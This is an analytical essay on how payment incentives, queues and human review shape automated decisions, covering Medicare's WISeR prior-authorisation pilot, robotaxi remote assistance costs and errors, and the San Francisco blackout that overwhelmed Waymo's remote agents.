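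Resubmissions are likely to cost the companies more. A company receives nothing for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it. The company also pays for handling every resubmission, but it can earn only one payment per request, however many times the doctor resubmits it. CMS argues that this encourages companies to decide correctly the first time.

Figures from Texas give an idea of how strong this effect could be. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that Cohere Health, which reviews requests there, approves about 62% on first submission and 84% after physician review. If the later approvals all followed a refusal and a resubmission, Cohere would lose its payment for 22 of every 38 refusals, or 58%. The average refusal in the example would then bring in $204 instead of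 $440. If every refused request came back once and needed another half hour of a clinician's time, the gain would fall to $54.

The figures could also mean that the software approved 62% of requests and Cohere's doctors approved another 22% before the company refused any. In that case, we can learn little from them about resubmissions. Either way, the doctors approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first, so they were not simply signing refusals prepared by software.

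The quality adjustment is weaker. CMS scores the companies on accuracy and timeliness, partly by auditing their decisions. It pays a company in full for a score of 85% or more, cuts its payments by 5% for a score from 60% to 84%, and cuts them by 10% for anything lower. A company that fell from the top band to the bottom could make up the loss with 11% more refusals that stand. CMS also has stronger penalties, including withholding payment and removing a company from the pilot. These could outweigh any gain from extra refusals, but only if CMS is willing to use them.

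CMS also lets the companies exempt doctors who have had at least 90% of their requests approved, over a minimum of ten requests. A company may lower that rate but not raise it, and Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, set it at 80% (Virtix Health, *WISeR Model*, 2026). A company earns nothing from an exempt doctor, so Virtix gave up possible payment for refusing as many as a fifth of some doctors' requests. A company interested only in refusals would be unlikely to do this. Virtix may have found that the requests cost more to process than the refusals earned, or needed to reduce its workload after CMS criticised its delays.

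### Backlogs and refusals in the first months

Much of what is known about the pilot's first months comes from CMS records released through a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed in March 2026. The records include contracts, weekly status reports and complaints from doctors. A later release contained letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson describes these letters in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

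| State | Company | What the records and press reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | On February 27, CMS wrote that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | On February 6, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | The online portal, due on January 5, had still not opened by an extended deadline of February 5 |
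| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Not among the four companies that received letters |
| Texas | Cohere Health | Not among the four; approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after review |
| Washington | Virtix Health | On March 17, CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and questioned its pattern of denials |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's payments. It also required a plan from Virtix for missing the three-day limit, according to Healthcare Dive. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and told CMS that it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. It said it had met the deadlines since February 28. The release contained no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

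*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), published by EFF, reports that Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software would not be ready. CMS would not postpone the start, so the company planned to approve every request automatically until it had finished the software. Automatic approval is the safest way for such a system to fail for patients, and it costs Medicare only the savings it hoped to make. But clinics still need to receive the approvals. In March, Ohio doctors complained of waiting weeks for answers, and one reported waits of more than six weeks for the tracking number that accompanies a decision. Innovaccer had expected far less work than it got. In a presentation to the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), it said it received 80 to 100 calls and messages each weekday, 70% of them about the status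 of a request.

In one extreme case in the released records, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days, but delays were not limited to a few requests. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. The hospitals had also hired staff to handle the paperwork.

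Patients also bore some of the burden. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every three months. In February his clinic told him during a visit that he now needed approval, so he had to make the trip twice and spent ten hours on the road for one injection. The clinic asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he didn't go. A slow answer lowers the company's quality score, but the company doesn't compensate patients for their time or pain.

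Refusals were also common. Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and EFF found that Virtix refused more than it approved. In its complaint, EFF compared the approval rates in Texas with a national rate of 92% in Medicare Advantage, according to AASM, the professional body for sleep medicine. The comparison is not a fair test of accuracy, because CMS picked treatments that it suspected were often unnecessary, whereas the Medicare Advantage rate covers requests of all kinds.

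A high refusal rate also does not prove that the payment contract caused it. A company may refuse a request because a document is missing or a form contains an error, and both were likely while clinics were learning a new system. If the contract were the main cause, refusal rates would likely be similar at all six companies, since CMS pays them by the same formula. The difference between Texas and Washington suggests that software, staffing and local medical practice mattered too. To separate these causes, an independent clinician would have to re-examine a sample of both refusals and approvals. CMS audits the companies' decisions, but House Democrats complained in a June letter that the agency had not yet released comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

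### A fall in treatments

Neprash and Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a large database of electronic health records, to count procedures in the six pilot states and in other states before and after WISeR began. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the results for the first six months.

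| Treatments | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| All other WISeR treatments | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% |

Compared with other states, injections fell by about 15% and the other WISeR treatments by about 20%. The last row shows treatments that CMS considered for the pilot but left out, so doctors did not need approval for them. These treatments probably resemble the ones in the pilot, so if some general change in the six states had reduced the use of such procedures, they should have fallen sharply too. The difference in that row was not statistically significant, so the approval requirement probably caused most of the fall in the WISeR treatments.

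The database also includes patients outside traditional Medicare, whom the pilot did not cover, so the effect on covered patients may have been larger than the averages. For example, if covered patients received half of the injections and nobody else's treatment changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among covered patients.

The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study can't determine whether the patients who went without treatment needed it. The counts would be the same whether the companies had stopped only useless injections or only helpful ones. They also combine patients whose requests were refused, patients still waiting for an answer, and patients whose doctors never asked because the paperwork was too much trouble. When a doctor doesn't ask, Medicare keeps the entire saving and the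 company earns nothing. No clinician reviews the case, so an audit of the companies' decisions would not reveal whether the patient should have had the treatment.

Neprash and Barnett found that the effect weakened from the first quarter to the second. The companies may have cleared their backlogs, with patients having their injections late. Doctors may also have learned which documents the reviewers wanted. If backlogs were a cause, some of the apparent savings were only postponed spending, and a full year of data would give a better estimate.

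Fewer procedures may not save much either. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicted a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on WISeR treatments. That spending has grown mainly because prices have risen, and prior authorisation does not control prices. CMS introduced standard nationwide payment rates for skin substitutes at the same time as WISeR, so it will be hard to tell whether the companies' reviews caused any fall in total spending.

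### The government's case and the attempts to end the pilot

CMS defends the pilot as a way to protect patients and public money. An unnecessary operation can injure someone, and a Medicare advisory commission estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. The agency cites four protections against wrongful refusals: clinician review, audits, unlimited resubmissions and the reviewing company's loss of payment after a successful appeal.

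It also cites results from earlier approval programmes in traditional Medicare. Medicare's spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. CMS credits prior authorisation with part of the fall. An evaluation of a similar programme for routine ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. These results are reasonable arguments for prior authorisation, but weaker ones for WISeR's payment method. CMS calls paying reviewers a share of the savings a "novel payment approach", so the earlier programmes reduced spending without it.

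The case for paying companies a share of savings is that it gives them a reason to invest in finding waste and costs the government little if they find none. A fee for each review would remove the incentive to refuse but might encourage hurried work. CMS could also pay the same fee for approvals and refusals, and add much larger bonuses or penalties based on audit results. A company's income would then depend on whether its decisions were right, but CMS would have to pay for enough audits to measure that reliably.

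Delays could do more harm if CMS extended the pilot to more urgent care. A June 2025 planning document, among the records EFF obtained, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. A four-week wait for approval could do far more harm to a patient who needs cancer treatment than to one who needs a knee operation, and the payment formula accounts for that harm only through the effect of lateness on the quality score.

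Opponents in Congress have tried to end the pilot. On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that the government should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. About a week later, Democrats in both chambers introduced resolutions to overturn the notice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *House and Senate Democrats move to overturn CMS’ WISeR AI prior auth*. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up its version.

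Opponents could also cut off the pilot's funding, an approach that has had some Republican support. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal funds for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and the temporary funding law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to add a ban. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and a House Democratic task force has already recommended abolishing the pilot. A ban would still need either the signature of the president, whose administration created WISeR, or enough votes to override a veto.

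## Robotaxis that ask remote workers for advice

A robotaxi company pays for all the human help its cars request, and unlike the reviewers in the Medicare pilot, it earns nothing extra when the human says no. It also bears much of the loss when one of its cars crashes. According to the cost model, such a company would ask for help about as often as it should, or slightly too often if it ignores the traffic waiting behind a stationary car. The advice is cheap, probably about a dollar a ride or less for Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Reputation is a stronger reason than cost for companies to limit requests, because many people take frequent requests as a sign that the car can't really drive itself.

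### What happens when the car is unsure

Remote assistance is advice that a person in another location gives a driverless vehicle when it requests help. Much of the public information about it comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in February and March 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the advice that Aurora's driverless trucks receive to what a dispatcher tells a human driver. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because its agents don't watch over any particular car and see one only when it requests help.

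According to Waymo's letter, the driving software sends a request when more context might help it handle an ambiguous situation. It may do so even if it is confident enough to proceed. The request goes to an available agent with the right certification. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, while others concern how to get around an obstacle. The software stays in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem before the agent answers. Answers usually arrive within seconds. The software compares them with what the sensors detect and can follow the advice, delay it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

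Motional's cars stop safely and send a proposed plan with their request for advice. The remote agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area.

If nobody answers, the vehicle has to stop safely on its own. An Aurora truck would pull off the freeway, and a Waymo car that loses its connection keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to stop. If Motional's agents can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it. A safe stop protects the people in the car but can delay traffic behind it.

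Waymo reduces that delay by asking early. If the software then resolves the request by itself, the agent has spent almost no time on it. The company can therefore use one threshold for sending a request and a lower one for stopping to wait for the answer.

### Advice and remote driving

Six of the seven companies say that their remote staff can't drive the vehicles. The seventh, Tesla, lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Remote driving can therefore shorten delays, but a slow connection is far more dangerous when a human is steering remotely than when the car drives itself in response to a suggestion.

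Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey that it had never used this tool outside training.

### Less than two minutes of labour per ride

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. The company then had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Waymo had kept such numbers confidential until then, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*.

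These figures work out at one agent for about 43 vehicles, but some of the fleet is always parked, charging or under repair. If the cars average 15 mph (an assumption), about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of labour a week, or just under 1.8 minutes per ride.

Waymo's letter and post don't include the cost of an agent, so the table uses several assumed rates, which are meant to cover benefits and supervision as well as wages.

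| Assumed cost per agent-hour | Cost per ride | Cost per mile | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.29 | 2.9 cents | $118,000 |
| $20 | $0.59 | 5.9 cents | $235,000 |
| $25 | $0.74 | 7.4 cents | $294,000 |
| $30 | $0.88 | 8.8 cents | $353,000 |
| $40 | $1.18 | 11.8 cents | $470,000 |

The $25 rate is the average if half the agents work in the United States at $40 an hour and half in the Philippines at $10. At that rate, remote assistance would cost about $3.8 million a quarter. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division also contains other businesses, but the agents' pay is clearly too small to explain the loss.

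The number of rides has grown since February. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in September in California alone, close to the February total for the whole service. The February count of agents appears to be the latest available, so the current cost per ride is uncertain. It has fallen if Waymo added agents more slowly than rides, which is plausible because the company says its cars now make materially fewer requests per mile. But Hubbard also reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Empty cars can need help too, and fares have to cover that cost.

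The averages also don't show busy periods. A company needs enough agents for times when many cars request help at once, as happened during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its advisers are and will make fewer cars available if necessary.

The delay from a single request can cost more than the advice. Thirty seconds of a remote worker's time costs 21 cents at $25 an hour. If the car blocks a lane for those 30 seconds, delaying its passenger and five drivers behind it, the wait costs the six of them a dollar in total, valuing their time at $20 an hour. Waymo may lose some business if the passenger is annoyed, but it doesn't pay the five drivers for their lost time.

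### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors then owned, was more open about how often its cars received help. In November 2023, shortly after California suspended its driverless permits over a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that remote staff were assisting the cars 2 to 4% of the time. The company said the cars requested help once every four to five miles. Vogt said the rate was already so low that reducing it much further would save little money.

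The arithmetic supports Vogt's remark, at least for a small fleet. Cruise said it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At $40 an hour per assistant, that is $2 to $2.67 per car for each hour on the road, far less than a human driver's wage. Halving the number of assistants for a fleet of 400 cars would save at most about $4.7 million a year, even if every car ran day and night.

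But the saving from fewer requests grows with the fleet, while the cost of writing better software doesn't have to. Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At February's ratio of agents to vehicles, it would need about 470 agents on duty, who would cost roughly $100 million a year at $25 an hour. Halving the requests could then save $50 million a year, enough to pay for a large team of engineers.

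Waymo's leaner staffing doesn't prove that its cars ask for less help than Cruise's did, though they may. Waymo's agents provide about 10.6 seconds of labour for each mile the fleet drives. At 15 mph a mile takes 240 seconds, so the agents could be helping up to 4.4% of the time if they were never idle, or 2.2% if they were busy half the time. Both figures are compatible with the range that Vogt gave for Cruise.

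The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle. That figure covered all of the company's operations staff, but it caused more confusion because it sounds as though each car had its own remote driver. A fleet of 400 cars would have 600 workers at that ratio, but with one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, it would need only 20 to 27 assistants on duty.

Waymo likewise employs or contracts far more mechanics, electricians, cleaners and depot staff than remote agents. Even the figure of 70 agents on duty implies about 300 full-time jobs, since filling one desk all week takes just over four people working 40 hours each. Of all these workers, only the agents have hours that depend on how readily the cars ask for help.

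### Half the agents in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. On the assumptions above, moving half the work abroad saves 44 cents a ride, or about $9 million a year. Cheaper advice gives Waymo less reason to limit how often its cars ask for help, so the move should improve reliability unless the overseas agents make more mistakes or answer too late.

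Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Markey and Buddy Carter, a Republican in the House of Representatives, have both objected to the practice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas. It argues that distance increases the risk of delays and disruption, that foreign centres may not be subject to US rules on security and data protection, and that a foreign driving licence is no substitute for knowing American road rules.

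Waymo replies that delay depends more on the layout of the network than on physical distance. Its median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those abroad, both of which it compares to the blink of an eye. The overseas agents must hold a Philippine driving licence, have a clean driving record, pass drug tests and speak good English, and Waymo trains them in local US road rules. Only US staff handle collisions and other complex events.

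The objection about delay is fairly weak. Markey's office notes that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer, but that is a tenth of a second in an exchange that takes several seconds. The office's evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can be dangerous comes from research on remote driving, and it acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Agents' knowledge of road rules is a more serious concern, because they sometimes have to interpret a sign or signal. Waymo measures how often each agent is correct, so it could settle much of this argument by publishing error rates for its US and Philippine centres on the same kinds of question.

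### A wrong answer about a school bus

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant came from the Michigan centre. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on a road like this one. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus,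 and nobody crashed.

The car's first decision was right, and asking for help made the outcome worse. The cost model accounts for such mistakes with the reviewer error rate, e, which matters more here than the price of labour. If an answer costs 21 cents and a wrong decision causes a loss of $1,000, the review cost changes the best threshold by only 0.0002. Leaving delay aside, the company should therefore have its cars ask whenever the human is more likely than the software to be right. To do that, it must know how often its agents are wrong about each kind of question.

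All seven companies told Markey that their software can refuse unsafe advice. Markey's office says the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The ability to refuse does protect against some errors. For example, if an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the sensors can detect the cyclist. It helps much less when the software asks a question because it can't determine the answer itself. In Austin, the car was stationary because of that uncertainty, and the agent's "No" removed it.

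Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't settle either point. The agent was not in the Philippines, so the incident is not evidence against the centres there in particular.

A wrong "yes" to that question would have made the car wait briefly, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child. The car should therefore require stronger evidence before it accepts a "no". It could ask a second agent, for about another 21 cents. If each agent wrongly answered "no" 2% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would do so once in 2,500 cases. The real benefit would be smaller, since a poor camera view could mislead both agents.

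A software fault, rather than remote staff, caused some of these violations. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes how Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars in November 2025. But Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on November 9, 2026, because most of the incidents had occurred after that update. The inquiry is meant to establish what caused the incidents, which could show how many involved bad advice.

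No crash occurred in Austin, so Waymo had no injury claims to pay. The children were the ones in danger, while Waymo faced investigations, a recall and bad publicity. Its cars otherwise have a strong safety record. By the company's own count, they have had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas.

### Why companies keep the rate of requests secret

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles used remote assistance and how often the remote worker's input changed the driving plan. All seven refused to say how often their vehicles needed help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, said the numbers could be misleading because companies don't measure them in a standard way.

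Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives, since most requests resolve on their own. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only the raw number, but it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't publish the number of requests that agents answered, or the share in which the answer changed what the car did, which Markey had also asked for.

The one trend Motional released is that the share of its remote sessions involving unusual stationary obstacles has fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that the software has become better at avoiding obstacles, but without the total number of sessions, we can't tell whether the cars now need less help overall.

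The companies have good reason to expect that a high number of requests for help would hurt them. Markey's office writes that frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy. On that view, a company whose cars ask for help when only slightly uncertain looks worse than one whose cars proceed without asking, even if the first company's cars are safer.

Damage to a company's reputation could easily cost more than the company pays its agents. Hong reports that investors have valued Waymo at $126 billion. A 0.1% fall in that valuation would cost them $126 million, about eight times the annual cost of remote assistance at $25 an hour. In the cost model, a penalty for each reported request works like a higher review cost borne entirely by the company, and it lowers the threshold. Keeping requests secret removes much of this pressure but prevents outsiders from checking whether the cars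 ask often enough.

### California's disengagement reports

California's experience shows how a published count can reward the wrong behaviour. For about a decade, the state required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements each year, meaning the times when automated driving was switched off and a human took over. Journalists and investors often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

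Critics in the industry objected that a company looked better if its test drivers waited to see whether the car would cope than if they took over at the first sign of trouble. A company could also improve its figures by testing on easy roads. Neither practice would make the software safer, and waiting longer to take over could make testing more dangerous.

The state replaced the reports in April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, accepts much of this criticism. It says the old reports did not provide meaningful safety insights because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The industry collectively opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety.

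Companies must now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably, but only if a test driver takes over in response. They no longer report takeovers made purely as a precaution. When they apply to make major changes to a driverless testing permit, such as where the cars may drive, they submit a year's worth of these failure reports, along with crash reports and braking data.

The old count gave drivers a reason to intervene too late. The new measure has a different weakness, because someone must decide whether a takeover followed a real failure or was only a precaution. The company decides first, and it may label some real failures as precautions because it benefits from doing so.

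Neither measure shows how often driverless cars ask for advice. Automated driving stays on during a remote assistance session, so a request does not count as a disengagement. A car without a test driver also has nobody on board to take over. A company could therefore report very few disengagements or failures even if its remote staff were constantly answering requests.

The department also dropped some proposals that would have revealed more about the people who support the cars. It had planned to require a permit for each remote assistant, but decided that this would be an unnecessary burden because assistants don't drive and often change jobs. Remote drivers still need permits. It also withdrew a requirement that companies report how many people they have to retrieve stranded cars, where those people are and how quickly they respond, after companies said that these details change with their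 operations. The department can still request information about particular incidents. But if an agent in California gave the same wrong answer as the one in Michigan, the mistake would not count as a reportable system failure, so the department would probably have to learn of it from a complaint or a bus camera before it could ask.

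## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's cars asked remote agents to confirm that they could cross. By early evening the cars were sending more requests than the agents could answer promptly. Some waited in intersections and traffic lanes, and Waymo cars blocked buses, firefighters and an ambulance. Waymo had designed its cars to ask readily, which makes sense when an answer takes seconds and costs about 20 cents. An agent's time was still cheap during the blackout, but the longer waits obstructed traffic.

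### Waymo's account

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases it also asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo acknowledged in the post that a spike in requests created a backlog, which added to the congestion.

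Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a January 30 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo says the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. Requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

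The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours, or nearly two per car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people moved the other cars by hand. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates how many cars were waiting for advice at dark signals, but it also leaves out shorter waits. Three weeks earlier, Waymo's lawyer had argued that even the raw number of stops was a trade secret, according to the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026).

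### The city's account

San Francisco gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm the cars caused from the harm the outage caused.

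The two accounts differ on when the trouble started. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation arrived at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. Dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at around 3 p.m. The surge in requests at 5 p.m. therefore can't explain every problem. Suspending the service didn't end the disruption either, since the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

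Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four such incidents. The city inferred from Waymo's percentages that as many as 64 cars in total could have been moved by hand, and the county transportation authority (SFCTA) puts the total at 63 or more.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline. So the backlog made it harder for the city to report the cars that were blocking its crews. But the hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

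### When every car asks at once

On an ordinary day, cars in a large fleet request help for mostly unrelated reasons, so requests arrive at a fairly steady rate and the company can hire enough agents to handle them. A blackout makes hundreds of cars uncertain about the same thing at the same time.

Waymo's accounts don't include the number of requests or the number of agents on duty that evening, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 140 a minute. If 120 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits for an agent. If 200 arrive, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request waits over four minutes. Even if requests then fall back to 120 a minute, the agents need another half hour to clear the queue.

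A car that asks for help five minutes into this surge waits about two minutes for an agent. It also adds 0.43 seconds to the wait for each of the 4,600 later requests that arrive before the queue clears. Those delays add up to 33 minutes, so one request causes about 35 minutes of waiting, nearly all of it for other cars.

This greatly lowers the best confidence threshold. Assume, as in the earlier robotaxi example, that a stationary car costs its passenger and the drivers behind it $2 a minute. A request then causes about $1 of delay on a quiet day and about $70 during the surge. If a wrong crossing costs $1,000 and agents never make mistakes, a car should ask when its risk of error is above about 0.12% on a quiet day but only above 7% during the surge, so the best threshold falls from 0.9988 to 0.93. A car that keeps the quiet-day setting during the surge will still ask about a crossing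 it is 99% sure of, causing $70 of delay to avoid an expected loss of $10.

A real queue of cars would differ in two ways. It can't grow beyond the size of the fleet, because a waiting car can't request help at another intersection. But a stopped car can block others, which may then need help themselves. Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*.

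The order in which agents answer requests matters for the same reason. An agent who takes requests as they arrive may advise a car in the middle of a line while the one at the front is still waiting. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would have.

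### A threshold that depends on the queue

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) works out how a system should change its threshold for deferring as its reviewers get busier. It models a team of limited size, so each deferred case delays those behind it, whereas much earlier research on learning to defer treats the cost of a human decision as fixed.

In their model, cases arrive at random times but at a constant average rate. Each has a risk score, and a higher score means a larger expected loss if the machine decides alone. A fixed number of reviewers handle the deferred cases and never make mistakes. The machine's reliability switches at random between better and worse states, and in a worse state the same score means a larger expected loss. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of errors, review labour and delay. The best rule is to defer a case when:

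**A(s, θ) ≥ c + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)**

Here A is the expected loss if the machine decides a case with risk score s while its reliability is in state θ, and c is the labour cost of a review. The number of cases waiting or under review is q, and V is the lowest expected total future cost. The difference between the two values of V is the cost of adding one more case to the queue, which Wang and Rachev call the shadow price of capacity. It was about $70 in the blackout example.

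The burden of deferring a case grows as the queue gets longer. A system should therefore require less confidence to decide alone when its reviewers are busy, and keep their time for the most doubtful cases. If the system becomes less reliable, it should defer more cases at any given queue length, provided the harm from its additional errors outweighs the harm from additional crowding.

No threshold in the model can make up for a lasting shortage of reviewers. Suppose an organisation sets a rule that its machine must never take more than a certain risk alone. If cases above that risk arrive faster, on average, than reviewers can handle them, the organisation must either break its rule or let the queue grow indefinitely, unless it hires more reviewers or accepts fewer cases. Waymo accepted fewer cases when it suspended its service.

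How this advice applies to the blackout depends on why the cars requested human help. If dark signals made them hesitate but didn't cause more driving mistakes, they should have requested help less often as the queue grew. If they were also making more mistakes, fewer requests would have reduced delays but led to more crashes, and it would have been safer to take cars off the road sooner. Waymo says its cars recognised the dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases, which supports the first explanation.

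The simulation in the paper is weaker evidence than the mathematics. Wang and Rachev report an average cost of 26.05 for their moving threshold, 55% lower than the 58.37 for a fixed one. But under the fixed threshold, the five reviewers had an average of only 0.22 cases between them at any time, so the machine was deferring almost nothing. Standard queueing formulas give a cost of about 23, less than the moving threshold's, for a fixed rule that defers every case with a risk score above 0.3. The paper also gives the reviewers' combined capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers at 1.2 each can handle only six. And because the average arrival rate never changes, the simulation doesn't test a surge like the one in San Francisco, where a moving threshold should help most.

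### Who bore the cost

| Who | Cost in the records |
|---|---|
| 911 dispatchers | 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, on a day with about 40% more emergency calls than average |
| Firefighters | Had to move a car at the substation; another car blocked a crew on its way to a fire |
| Ambulance crew and patient | A 40-minute delay |
| Transit riders | Seven incidents in which Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, with one delay of 41 minutes |
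| Police | Directed traffic at dark intersections, with no separate count of time spent on Waymo's cars |
| Other drivers | Waited behind stationary cars, with no total available |
| Waymo | Lost fares, interrupted rides and more than 60 cars to move |

Some of these costs were small when measured in wages. At $60 an hour (an invented figure), the dispatchers' time on the hotline was worth $156. But the city received nearly 1,200 more emergency calls than on an average day, and a dispatcher on hold with Waymo had less time for them. The cost to transit riders could easily exceed the cost of the missing advice. If the transit vehicle that was delayed 41 minutes was carrying 40 people, their time was worth about $550 at $20 an hour, enough to pay a remote agent for 22 hours at $25 an hour.

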